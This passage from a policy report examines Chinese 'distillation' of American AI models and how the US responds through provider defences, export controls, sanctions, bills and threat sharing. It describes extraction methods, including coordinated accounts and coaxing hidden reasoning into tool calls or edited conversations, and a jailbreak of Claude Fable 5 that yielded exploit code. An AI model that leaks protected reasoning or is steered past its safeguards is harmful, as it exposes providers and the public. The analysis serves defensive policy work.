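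The Chinese officials are right about the technique, which American developers use every day on their own models. But that does not justify using false names or disguising locations. American courts have not yet decided whether such methods are illegal.

Some Chinese researchers see a danger for China too. The Shanghai Jiao Tong team that used o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

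### Finding the accounts

A single request from someone copying a model can look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give conclusions "supported by complete and transparent reasoning", which any business might send. The request becomes suspicious when hundreds of connected accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

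Providers therefore look for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that separate suspicious requests from normal ones, and compares how accounts behave. Accounts that share a payment method or send similar questions at coordinated times may belong to one operation. Anthropic found both signs in DeepSeek's traffic. The agencies also want model developers, cloud companies and aggregators to compare what they see, because each may see only a small part of a campaign.

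Closing accounts achieves little by itself. When Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. Identity checks make replacements harder to set up. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that copiers used most often. These checks are a sensible defence, but they also mean more paperwork and delay for students, researchers and small companies.

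Detection also works only if the copier is the one asking the questions. Martindale points out that a company can instead buy conversations that other people have already had with a model. Those people may be ordinary customers, so their accounts wouldn't look unusual. A provider could forbid customers from selling their conversations but would struggle to find out when they did.

### Guarding the reasoning

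In October 2026 Anthropic announced that new restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers were extracting by a factor of 10 to 100 (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

Anthropic described this as early evidence, and the figure can include only the extraction it detected. If copiers switched to a method that was harder to detect, the defence would look more successful than it was. They may also switch to another provider. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays allegations that the two Chinese companies turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its safeguards. If they did, Anthropic reduced the copying of its own models partly by diverting it to a competitor.

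OpenAI followed in November with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes an approach that combines changes to model training with detection and enforcement. O'Shei describes two of the technical measures. Copiers had tried to make a model put its hidden reasoning into the instructions it sends to other software, so OpenAI now scans those instructions before customers receive them. OpenAI also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it, so a copier can't change the context and then ask the model to explain its previous thoughts.

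In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Even at the lower rate, a copier would need only about 500,000 attempts to collect 1,000 reasoning traces, the number that Muennighoff and colleagues used. That is far fewer than the 13 million requests MiniMax made to Claude. The new barrier is therefore most useful together with account monitoring, which could stop a campaign long before it reached half a million attempts. In October, security researchers reported a flaw in OpenAI's handling of reasoning traces that could have made distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*).

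Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to follow what an AI agent is doing during a long task. A reasoning trace often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, though it is not a completely reliable record of how the model reached its decision. A customer who can't read the trace may not notice the problem until the agent has deleted a file or changed the wrong system. Hiding traces also hinders outside safety researchers, who study them to learn whether a model is planning something its users did not ask for.

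A provider could reduce this drawback by showing full traces only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This would favour large companies and well-known universities, and a dishonest customer could still sell the traces.

Filters also block some legitimate work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers below 0.1%, and adds that Anthropic may charge customers for blocked requests. A rate that low would hardly bother someone who asks a few questions a day, but an automated agent may send 200 requests during one task. If false positives were independent and occurred at the full 0.1% rate, the agent would have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one.

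### Altering the answers

The agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. The copier might then train on poor data for months without knowing why the student had not improved. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this idea in *Antidistillation Sampling*. Their method changes the teacher's word choices to make its reasoning harder to learn from, while trying to keep the final answer correct. Stronger protection reduces the teacher's accuracy more.

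The agencies say the Chinese companies already use quality tests to detect countermeasures. A copier could send questions with known answers through different accounts and drop any account that received worse responses.

Secretly giving worse answers is more dangerous for honest users than openly blocking them. Users who are blocked know it and can complain or use another model, but those who receive a subtly worse answer may put faulty code into a product or publish a misleading measurement of the model's abilities. Researchers who test models are especially likely to come under suspicion because, like people trying to copy a model, they send thousands of similar questions in a short time.

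Anthropic has said it wants countermeasures that do not make the service worse for legitimate customers. A provider that alters its answers could meet that standard only if it were nearly certain who was asking, and with that much certainty it could close the account instead. Altering answers is a poor general response to unusual traffic. It is easiest to justify when a provider wants to keep a known copier occupied without letting the copier know it has been detected.

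### A bill for common guidance

Companies currently decide for themselves what counts as suspicious and how to respond. In October 2026 Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act to give them common federal guidance. The bill would direct NIST to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST's director could add specific people or organisations to the list of concern. The bill would also set up a separate round table on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

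Harrigan argued that other countries can stay six to 12 months behind the United States while spending 5% to 10% as much. He gave no source for these figures. They would be hard to reconcile with the large sums that Chinese companies spend on their own chips and research, though they explain why Congress is interested.

NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. This definition could be the most useful part of the bill. It would probably have to depend on how someone got the answers, such as by using false identities or evading a block, because the training is the same whether or not the teacher model's owner agreed to it. The definition could also protect researchers by specifying which kinds of large-scale testing providers should leave alone.

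Limiting the guidance to four countries makes sense as foreign policy but matters less for the technical work. A provider usually cannot tell where a request began when it comes through a transfer station, and an American rival could copy a model by the same methods. The standards would have to address behaviour on an account, whatever the user's nationality. The bill would not require developers to adopt them.

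## Export controls, blacklists and sanctions

Prosecutors need a defendant in the courtroom, and most of the people accused of copying American models are in China. With export controls and sanctions, officials can restrict where a company sends its technology, or cut a foreign company off from American goods and banks, without a trial. The US government has twice applied export controls to frontier models and both times dropped them within about four months. It has publicly accused Chinese developers of copying models but has been reluctant to penalise them for it.

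### How data can be exported

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology (information needed to develop, produce or use a product). Sending controlled information abroad is an export, whether on a drive or over the internet. A company that copies controlled weights from its server in Virginia to its server in Singapore has exported them, even if nobody else receives them. Under certain conditions, data that stays encrypted the whole way can cross a border without counting as an export, but giving a foreign recipient the key may require a licence.

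Information can also count as exported without leaving the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, the law treats this as an export to China, or a *deemed export*, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. Reading a document on a screen or hearing an explanation can be enough. The rule applies to any *foreign person*, a term that excludes US citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees. More than half of the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026). Some of them will be permanent residents, but a strict control on a model could still prevent a large part of a company's staff from doing their work.

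The regulations do not cover published information. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer can no longer control a model's weights once it has released them for anyone to download.

Export law restricts a model's owner much more than it restricts a thief. An insider who sends controlled weights abroad without a licence commits an extra crime. If the violation is wilful, the maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for ordinary trade-secret theft. But the law does little to deter a hacker who is already in another country. Its main use against theft is to set conditions on where owners store their weights and who may see them.

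### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, published its first rule on model weights on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule, called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, concerned sales of AI chips, but it also created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

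The category covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as the 2023 reporting duty. Sending their weights to any other country required a licence. An exception let companies based in the United States or 18 close allies keep weights in most countries, though not in China or others under a US arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt. BIS also did not intend to control closed models less capable than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download the open one instead.

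Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the AI diffusion rule as an attempt to spread the benefits of AI while protecting national security. For model weights, the rule let companies serve foreign customers from foreign data centres if they met security conditions there. Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three of its data-centre conditions (BIS, 2025).

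BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered foreign companies that train models on rented American computers. It required cloud providers to treat a request for help training a model large enough to fall into the new category as a warning sign if the customer was based in certain countries. Such a customer would own the finished weights and would probably want to transfer them to its home country.

This was the closest the federal government has come to a binding security standard for commercial weights. It had a large gap, because it would not have required a company that kept all its weights in the United States to protect them any better. The gap was less serious because keeping weights only in the United States leaves a thief fewer copies to attack.

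On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule, BIS told its officials not to enforce it. BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the dozens of countries whose chip purchases it limited. Those complaints were mainly about chips, and the conditions on weights were much less controversial. BIS abandoned those conditions too, and does not appear to have written a general control on weights since.

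### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried again, this time with a private "is-informed" letter to one company. Officials can use these letters to tell an exporter that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not restrict. They had often sent them to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

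- **9 June:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.
- **12 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
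- **26 June:** Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos 5, according to the text in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **30 June:** Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose them.

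The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, and all could write the same exploit code. The weaker models included Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, so denying Fable 5 to users in China would not have denied them this particular ability.

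Anthropic had an interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Unless the government had other evidence it has not released, the Amazon finding was a weak reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people.

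The controls led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

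Other companies have learned less about what would trigger such an order. Kessler said the letter had not gone through an interagency review because is-informed letters, unlike export licences, do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick what standard he applied, whether he had tested other models against it, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first.

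### Weights, access or both

The June letter restricted the "Mythos or Fable models" without singling out their weights. Sending the weights abroad would presumably have required a licence, but the people immediately affected were those who used the models over the internet and never received the weights.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says BIS's letter was legally new in two ways. BIS had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Information counts as technology only if it is required to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and the letter did not name one. BIS had also never treated remote access to a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server is not an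 export if the customer receives no technology or source code.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS the power to regulate remote access. Mayer Brown observes that the bill's existence suggests its supporters do not think BIS already has that power. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreign person, including Canadians and Anthropic's foreign staff.

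Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Now that Lutnick has lifted it, the court may never decide the main question.

The question of whether using a hosted model counts as an export matters for distillation as well as for ordinary customers. If it does, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require licences for Chinese developers' access to American models, and a reseller that secretly provided access could be breaking export law as well as a company's terms. If BIS's earlier opinions are right, the reseller breaks no export rule, because its customers receive only answers. Congress could settle this with a statute, which would be a sounder basis than a private letter.

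The June controls did little to prevent theft. They kept Anthropic's foreign staff away from two models for two weeks but did not require Anthropic to guard its weights any better. The America First Policy Institute points out that the controls named only those two models. It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and was not subject to the controls, so foreign employees could have used a more capable model than the one Lutnick had kept from them. The institute wants the government to have access to unreleased models, or at least regular reports on them. It is right that these models are an especially valuable target, but restricting staff by nationality is a crude way to guard them because it excludes most honest foreign employees and would not stop a dishonest American.

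### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, software or technology. For many of them, BIS refuses by default. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list.

The committee can list a company without proving a crime if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national-security or foreign-policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. In November 2026 it listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia because of the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule included no claim that any diversion had occurred. Under this standard, the government could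 probably list a company for large-scale distillation without new legislation.

Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the United States had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October. The November additions concerned chips, and there is no sign that any Chinese developer had been listed or sanctioned for distillation by early December.

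The government came close to listing DeepSeek for a different reason. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company had allegedly helped China's military and intelligence services. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. S&P Global cites a finding by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008. Because the obstacle was diplomatic, more evidence of distillation might not have led to a listing.

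BIS put Z.AI, then known as Zhipu, on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. American security agencies nevertheless named it in September 2026 as one of six companies distilling American models on a large scale. The listing made it harder for Z.AI to buy American chips but did not stop it from getting American models' answers through resellers. It also does not prevent Americans from using Z.AI's models, since the list restricts only what a company may receive from the United States.

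### Restricting computing power

Anyone who copies a model by training on its answers also needs chips. The think tank IAPS therefore asked the Commerce Department in the spring to consider Chinese companies' remote access to American chips in other countries.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 does much of what IAPS wanted, though it is not specifically a penalty for distillation. It uses licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The companies had been renting these chips because they could not import them. Speedmatrix, one of the firms listed with Megaspeed, had reportedly been running Nvidia chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, another of the six companies accused in September.

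The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) has some of the best evidence so far on what slows Chinese AI developers. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, in November. People familiar with the matter said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new chip rule could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.

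These accounts come from anonymous sources, and a company that is behind schedule may prefer to blame Washington. They still suggest that company defences and chip controls have caused delays that public accusations did not, though development has not stopped. In the same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model a quarter of the size, and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion weights.

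Chip controls also affect every Chinese developer that depends on foreign data centres, whether or not it has copied anything. They can slow a rival country's industry, but they do little to discourage copying, because a company that stops distilling still faces the same restrictions.

### Sanctions for stolen trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to identify foreign persons who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The theft must also pose a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy or economic health. The Act also covers anyone who gave the thieves significant support, and the chief executives and directors of the companies involved.

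The president must impose at least five penalties from a list of twelve on each company. The list includes freezing its property, denying it export licences, cutting it off from large American loans and barring it from federal contracts. Individuals face a freeze on their property and a ban on entering the United States. The president can waive the sanctions in the national interest.

The Act's sponsors mainly had China in mind. The government did not use it for more than three years. On 24 February 2026 it imposed sanctions on Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, along with his company Matrix (which trades as Operation Zero) and an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) calls this the first action under the Act.

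Operation Zero, a Russian broker, buys and sells *exploits*, techniques for breaking into software through its flaws. Between 2022 and 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian employee of an American defence contractor, stole eight exploits that were his employer's trade secrets, according to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). He sold them to Operation Zero. The State Department sanctioned the broker and its affiliates, and the Treasury imposed its own sanctions on the same day. The asset freeze also covers any company that the sanctioned parties own by half or more, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026).

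Williams had pleaded guilty before the sanctions, so officials did not have to argue about whether a theft had taken place. The government's October 2026 sanctions on Linwei Ding's start-up Zhisuan and four connected entities also followed a conviction. In both cases an insider had copied files that plainly qualified as trade secrets. The sanctions supplemented criminal law by reaching the foreign businesses that prosecutors could not.

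The Act is harder to apply to distillation. The president can impose sanctions without a court verdict, but would have to treat what the copier extracted as a stolen trade secret, and no American court appears to have accepted that yet. IAPS therefore wants Congress to declare that companies officially identified as extracting models have engaged in significant trade-secret theft. This would make the sanctions easier to impose and avoid the question of whether a model's answers can be secret when any customer can buy them.

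### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283, a bill written specifically to address distillation, would not rely on trade-secret law. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. It targets "model extraction attacks", in which foreign actors extract "key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models, as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies ‘Exploiting’ AI Models*. The bill would not cover a Chinese company that learned from an American open-weight model.

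The bill sets out a process for identifying and punishing those responsible:

1. Within 180 days, the Commerce Department determines which entities from countries of concern have carried out such attacks. It also identifies "fraudulent account network providers", the resellers who help users there get around companies' geographic restrictions.
2. The department puts the names on a public AI Model Extraction Attackers List and sends Congress a report 30 days after the assessment, with yearly updates for three years.
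3. The committee that runs the Entity List votes on whether to add the named entities and certain affiliates that they mostly own.
4. The president may freeze the property of named entities under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American financial sanctions.

The assessment must also cover the attackers' methods, any help they received from foreign governments, and the economic and security effects. Huizenga's original text assigned this work to the State Department, but a committee amendment moved it to Commerce, which already runs export controls.

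The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Just Security wrote in the spring that supporters might attach it to the annual defence act. Even if they succeeded that month, the Commerce Department's first assessment would not be due until about mid-2027.

### Terms of service and thin evidence

A copier differs from an ordinary customer mostly by breaking the provider's rules about who may open an account and what they may do with the answers. No American statute, for example, forbids people in China from using a chatbot hosted in the United States. Critics can therefore object that H.R. 8283 would use federal sanctions to enforce private contracts, which the companies write and can change whenever they like.

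The objection is only partly convincing. Many laws, including those on trespass and trade secrets, depend on whether the owner gave permission. The conduct that Anthropic and the security agencies described went well beyond breaking a contract. But if a company could meet the bill's definition just by breaching terms of service, officials could treat a dispute that belongs in civil court as grounds for sanctions.

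Just Security supports the bill but acknowledges that the debate had until then relied on disclosures by the targeted companies for evidence. The agencies' advisory in September added an official accusation, but some of its dates are wrong. The Chinese foreign ministry calls the claims groundless.

Huizenga argues that extraction is theft of American intellectual property, and that the stakes are rising because the newest models have powerful cyber capabilities. Supporters can also answer the complaint about evidence, because the bill would require the government to investigate before punishing anyone. Just Security particularly values the requirement to examine how much distillation contributes to each company's models, which nobody outside those companies now knows. That requirement is the best argument for the bill. The public list would be useful even without sanctions if officials published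 enough of their reasoning for outsiders to check it. A bare list of names drawn from classified files would add little to the September advisory.

Just Security also defends the bill's sanctions section for saying that the president "may" act, because this discretion gives Chinese companies a reason to bargain and to stop copying. But the decision in June not to list DeepSeek shows the weakness of that approach, since a threat will not deter companies for long if officials repeatedly put it aside for diplomatic reasons.

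Blocking sanctions would also hurt some American companies. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on a Moonshot model. If the president froze Moonshot's property, companies like Anysphere would need to know whether they could keep using models they had already downloaded. Cloud providers would have to screen more customers and their affiliates. Just Security recommends licences and wind-down periods to limit the damage.

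Sanctions cannot undo the release of a copied model. Once a Chinese developer releases a distilled model as open weights, other laboratories can learn from it without contacting an American company, and penalties on the developer do not apply to those laboratories.

IAPS wants the bill to also let departments share information about extraction more freely and bar federal agencies from using models made by companies found responsible, with exceptions for security and research.

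### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation, which began in April, also examined the models' origins, data and "potential for unauthorized distillation", according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

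One of the report's five findings is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. Sanctions for extraction would not stop that supply, because data that an American company provides willingly is not stolen.

The committees' public evidence is stronger on the adoption of Chinese models than on extraction. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. Those companies could explain why they chose Chinese models, but not how the developers had trained them. For evidence of extraction, the House Homeland Security Committee relies partly on the September advisory. The committees also received classified briefings, and the report has a classified annex, so they may have seen better evidence than they could publish.

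The report groups its recommendations under five headings, one of which is "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". That part takes up about one page out of roughly 50, while the part on sharing threat information and strengthening defences takes up about five. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts 12 recommendations in all. They include:

- barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
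- requiring an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, so that buyers can see which models it contains
- evaluating Chinese models systematically
- building an American open-weight alternative.

The ban would reduce the reward for copying by keeping copied models out of part of the American market. It would be easier to apply than a sanction for distillation, because officials would need to know only who developed a model, not how. But it would therefore treat a Chinese developer that had copied nothing the same as one that had copied a great deal. It would also be hard to enforce without the bill of materials, because a company can download a model, adapt it and sell it under another name.

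The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. A competitive American open-weight model would give those companies another option without the government having to prove theft. It would do less to protect the closed models whose outputs copiers use for training, because those models would still be worth copying as long as they were better than the free ones.

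## Sharing threat information between companies and government

Before the government can penalise a foreign company for copying a model, someone has to work out who copied it, and the evidence is usually spread among several organisations. Each AI developer sees only the traffic on its own service. An intelligence agency may know who is behind an attack but not which accounts the attacker uses. Officials and companies have set up several ways to share information. Almost all are voluntary, and few deal directly with the theft of AI secrets.

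### A campaign seen in pieces

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of copying its Claude models, and OpenAI later linked people associated with Moonshot to a campaign against its own models. The security agencies' September advisory also named Gemini and Grok as targets of Moonshot and five other companies. Resellers carried much of the traffic, and when a provider blocked one route, they switched to another.

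A ban by one provider therefore does little to stop such a campaign, but that provider can help the others by sharing what it learned. If Anthropic passes on a copier's network addresses, payment patterns and typical request wording, OpenAI can search its own logs for them.

Governments can share information that no company could find out alone. An intelligence agency might learn, for example, that a foreign intelligence service plans to recruit an engineer at a particular laboratory. The White House promised in April to tell developers which foreign actors were trying to distil their models. The agencies' main public warning came more than six months after Anthropic's report, though officials may have briefed companies privately before then.

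Companies also have reasons not to share threat information. A developer that warns a competitor helps that competitor and may reveal weaknesses in its own defences. It benefits only if the competitor shares warnings in return, so a standing agreement is more likely to work than occasional goodwill.

| Channel | Who runs it | Does it deal with theft? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
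| AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook | CISA | Yes, if someone breaks in | Voluntary guidance, published January 2025 |
| AI-ISAC | Homeland Security is due to lead it | Probably, among other threats | No sign of a launch |
| ANCHOR-CI | Homeland Security | Members could discuss it | Set up in 2026 without its predecessor's legal protection |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | No, only software flaws | Launched July 2026 |
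| Frontier Model Forum | Six AI developers | Yes, including unauthorised distillation | Members have shared information under a 2025 agreement |

### Reporting an attack to CISA

CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies that build or use AI can report attacks and weaknesses to the agency. The reports go through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry and other governments. CISA says about 150 AI specialists helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

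The playbook includes a checklist of what to send. After a theft of weights, a company could report the intruder's network addresses, the times it saw them, the model affected and the data stolen. It could also name a suspect and say how confident it was. CISA checks the report, combines it with other information and anonymises it. The agency may then warn other victims, publish advice or help disrupt the attacker's servers.

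Colour-coded labels specify how widely threat information may be shared. The strictest label limits it to named recipients, while the least strict allows public release. Within these limits, CISA may share the information with other companies, federal agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners.

This system suits break-ins, which leave technical traces that other companies can look for. It is less suited to insiders who copy files they are allowed to read, and a company facing that kind of theft would more likely turn to the FBI or the IPR Center. It also fits distillation poorly, because the checklist includes the prompt that made an attack succeed, while a copier's individual prompts often look ordinary and only the pattern across many accounts reveals the copying.

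How useful reporting is also depends on what CISA sends back. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said CISA was issuing fewer alerts because the federal government had fewer staff and less money for cybersecurity.

### The planned AI centre

Banking, health care, water and other industries have information-sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where members exchange warnings. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first for a technology rather than an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, and agencies could then warn other businesses about attacks or weaknesses in AI models.

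In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen told reporters that the AI information-sharing centre was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating what private groups already did. The centre does not appear to have launched by early December, more than 16 months after the plan came out.

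It is also unclear how much the centre would help AI developers protect their own secrets. The plan describes sharing information about AI-security threats across critical infrastructure, so the centre could mainly warn banks and hospitals about attackers who use AI. A frontier developer would gain more from a centre that also covered stolen weights, suspicious job applicants and distillation.

### ANCHOR-CI and its missing protection

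The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) is a set of advisory councils in which officials and companies discuss cyber and physical threats. It replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security closed in March 2025.

*Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, explains that companies valued the old council because federal rules on open meetings and public records did not apply to it, so they could speak with less fear of disclosure or antitrust trouble. After it closed, oil and gas leaders refused to give the government the findings of a cybersecurity working group. They also cancelled a meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share.

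DHS set up ANCHOR-CI about 15 months after closing CIPAC, but ANCHOR-CI's founding document leaves out the legal protections that CIPAC gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government needed to address the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

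An AI developer has little reason to tell the councils about a theft of its weights while those risks remain. The councils are also better suited to discussing long-term threats than to passing on an attacker's address within the hour. Andersen had said that CIPAC's replacement would allow working groups on particular topics, so one on AI theft is possible.

### Gold Eagle and software flaws

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for software flaws, which AI models now find in large numbers. The White House (2026) launched it in July under Executive Order 14409. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon.

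Companies and researchers submit the flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. The clearinghouse is meant to check that each flaw is real, merge duplicate reports and decide which flaws are most urgent. Software makers and operators of important systems then receive the findings and any available fixes.

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that companies should still report active incidents through other channels, so a developer that sees its weights leaving the network should not start with Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle may still prevent some thefts, because AI companies run much of the same software as everyone else. Speed matters because patches often come too late. In March, the security firm Mandiant said that they arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered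 vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

The experts in that article doubted that Gold Eagle could do all its jobs. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's makers first. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target. A thief who broke into the store could learn of flaws in an AI developer's systems before anyone had fixed them.

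Moussouris still thought that sorting real flaws from noise and sending fixes to everyone affected would have "real value" if the government did it well. She wanted officials to set a baseline for judging results, because otherwise nobody would know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

### Exchange between rival developers

The most direct exchange of information about theft is between companies, without a government agency as intermediary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

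Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share information about threats, including attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they can exchange details of suspected attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack. The Forum says members have shared information in all three categories, but its examples, such as collections of jailbreaks, do not show whether this sharing has stopped a theft.

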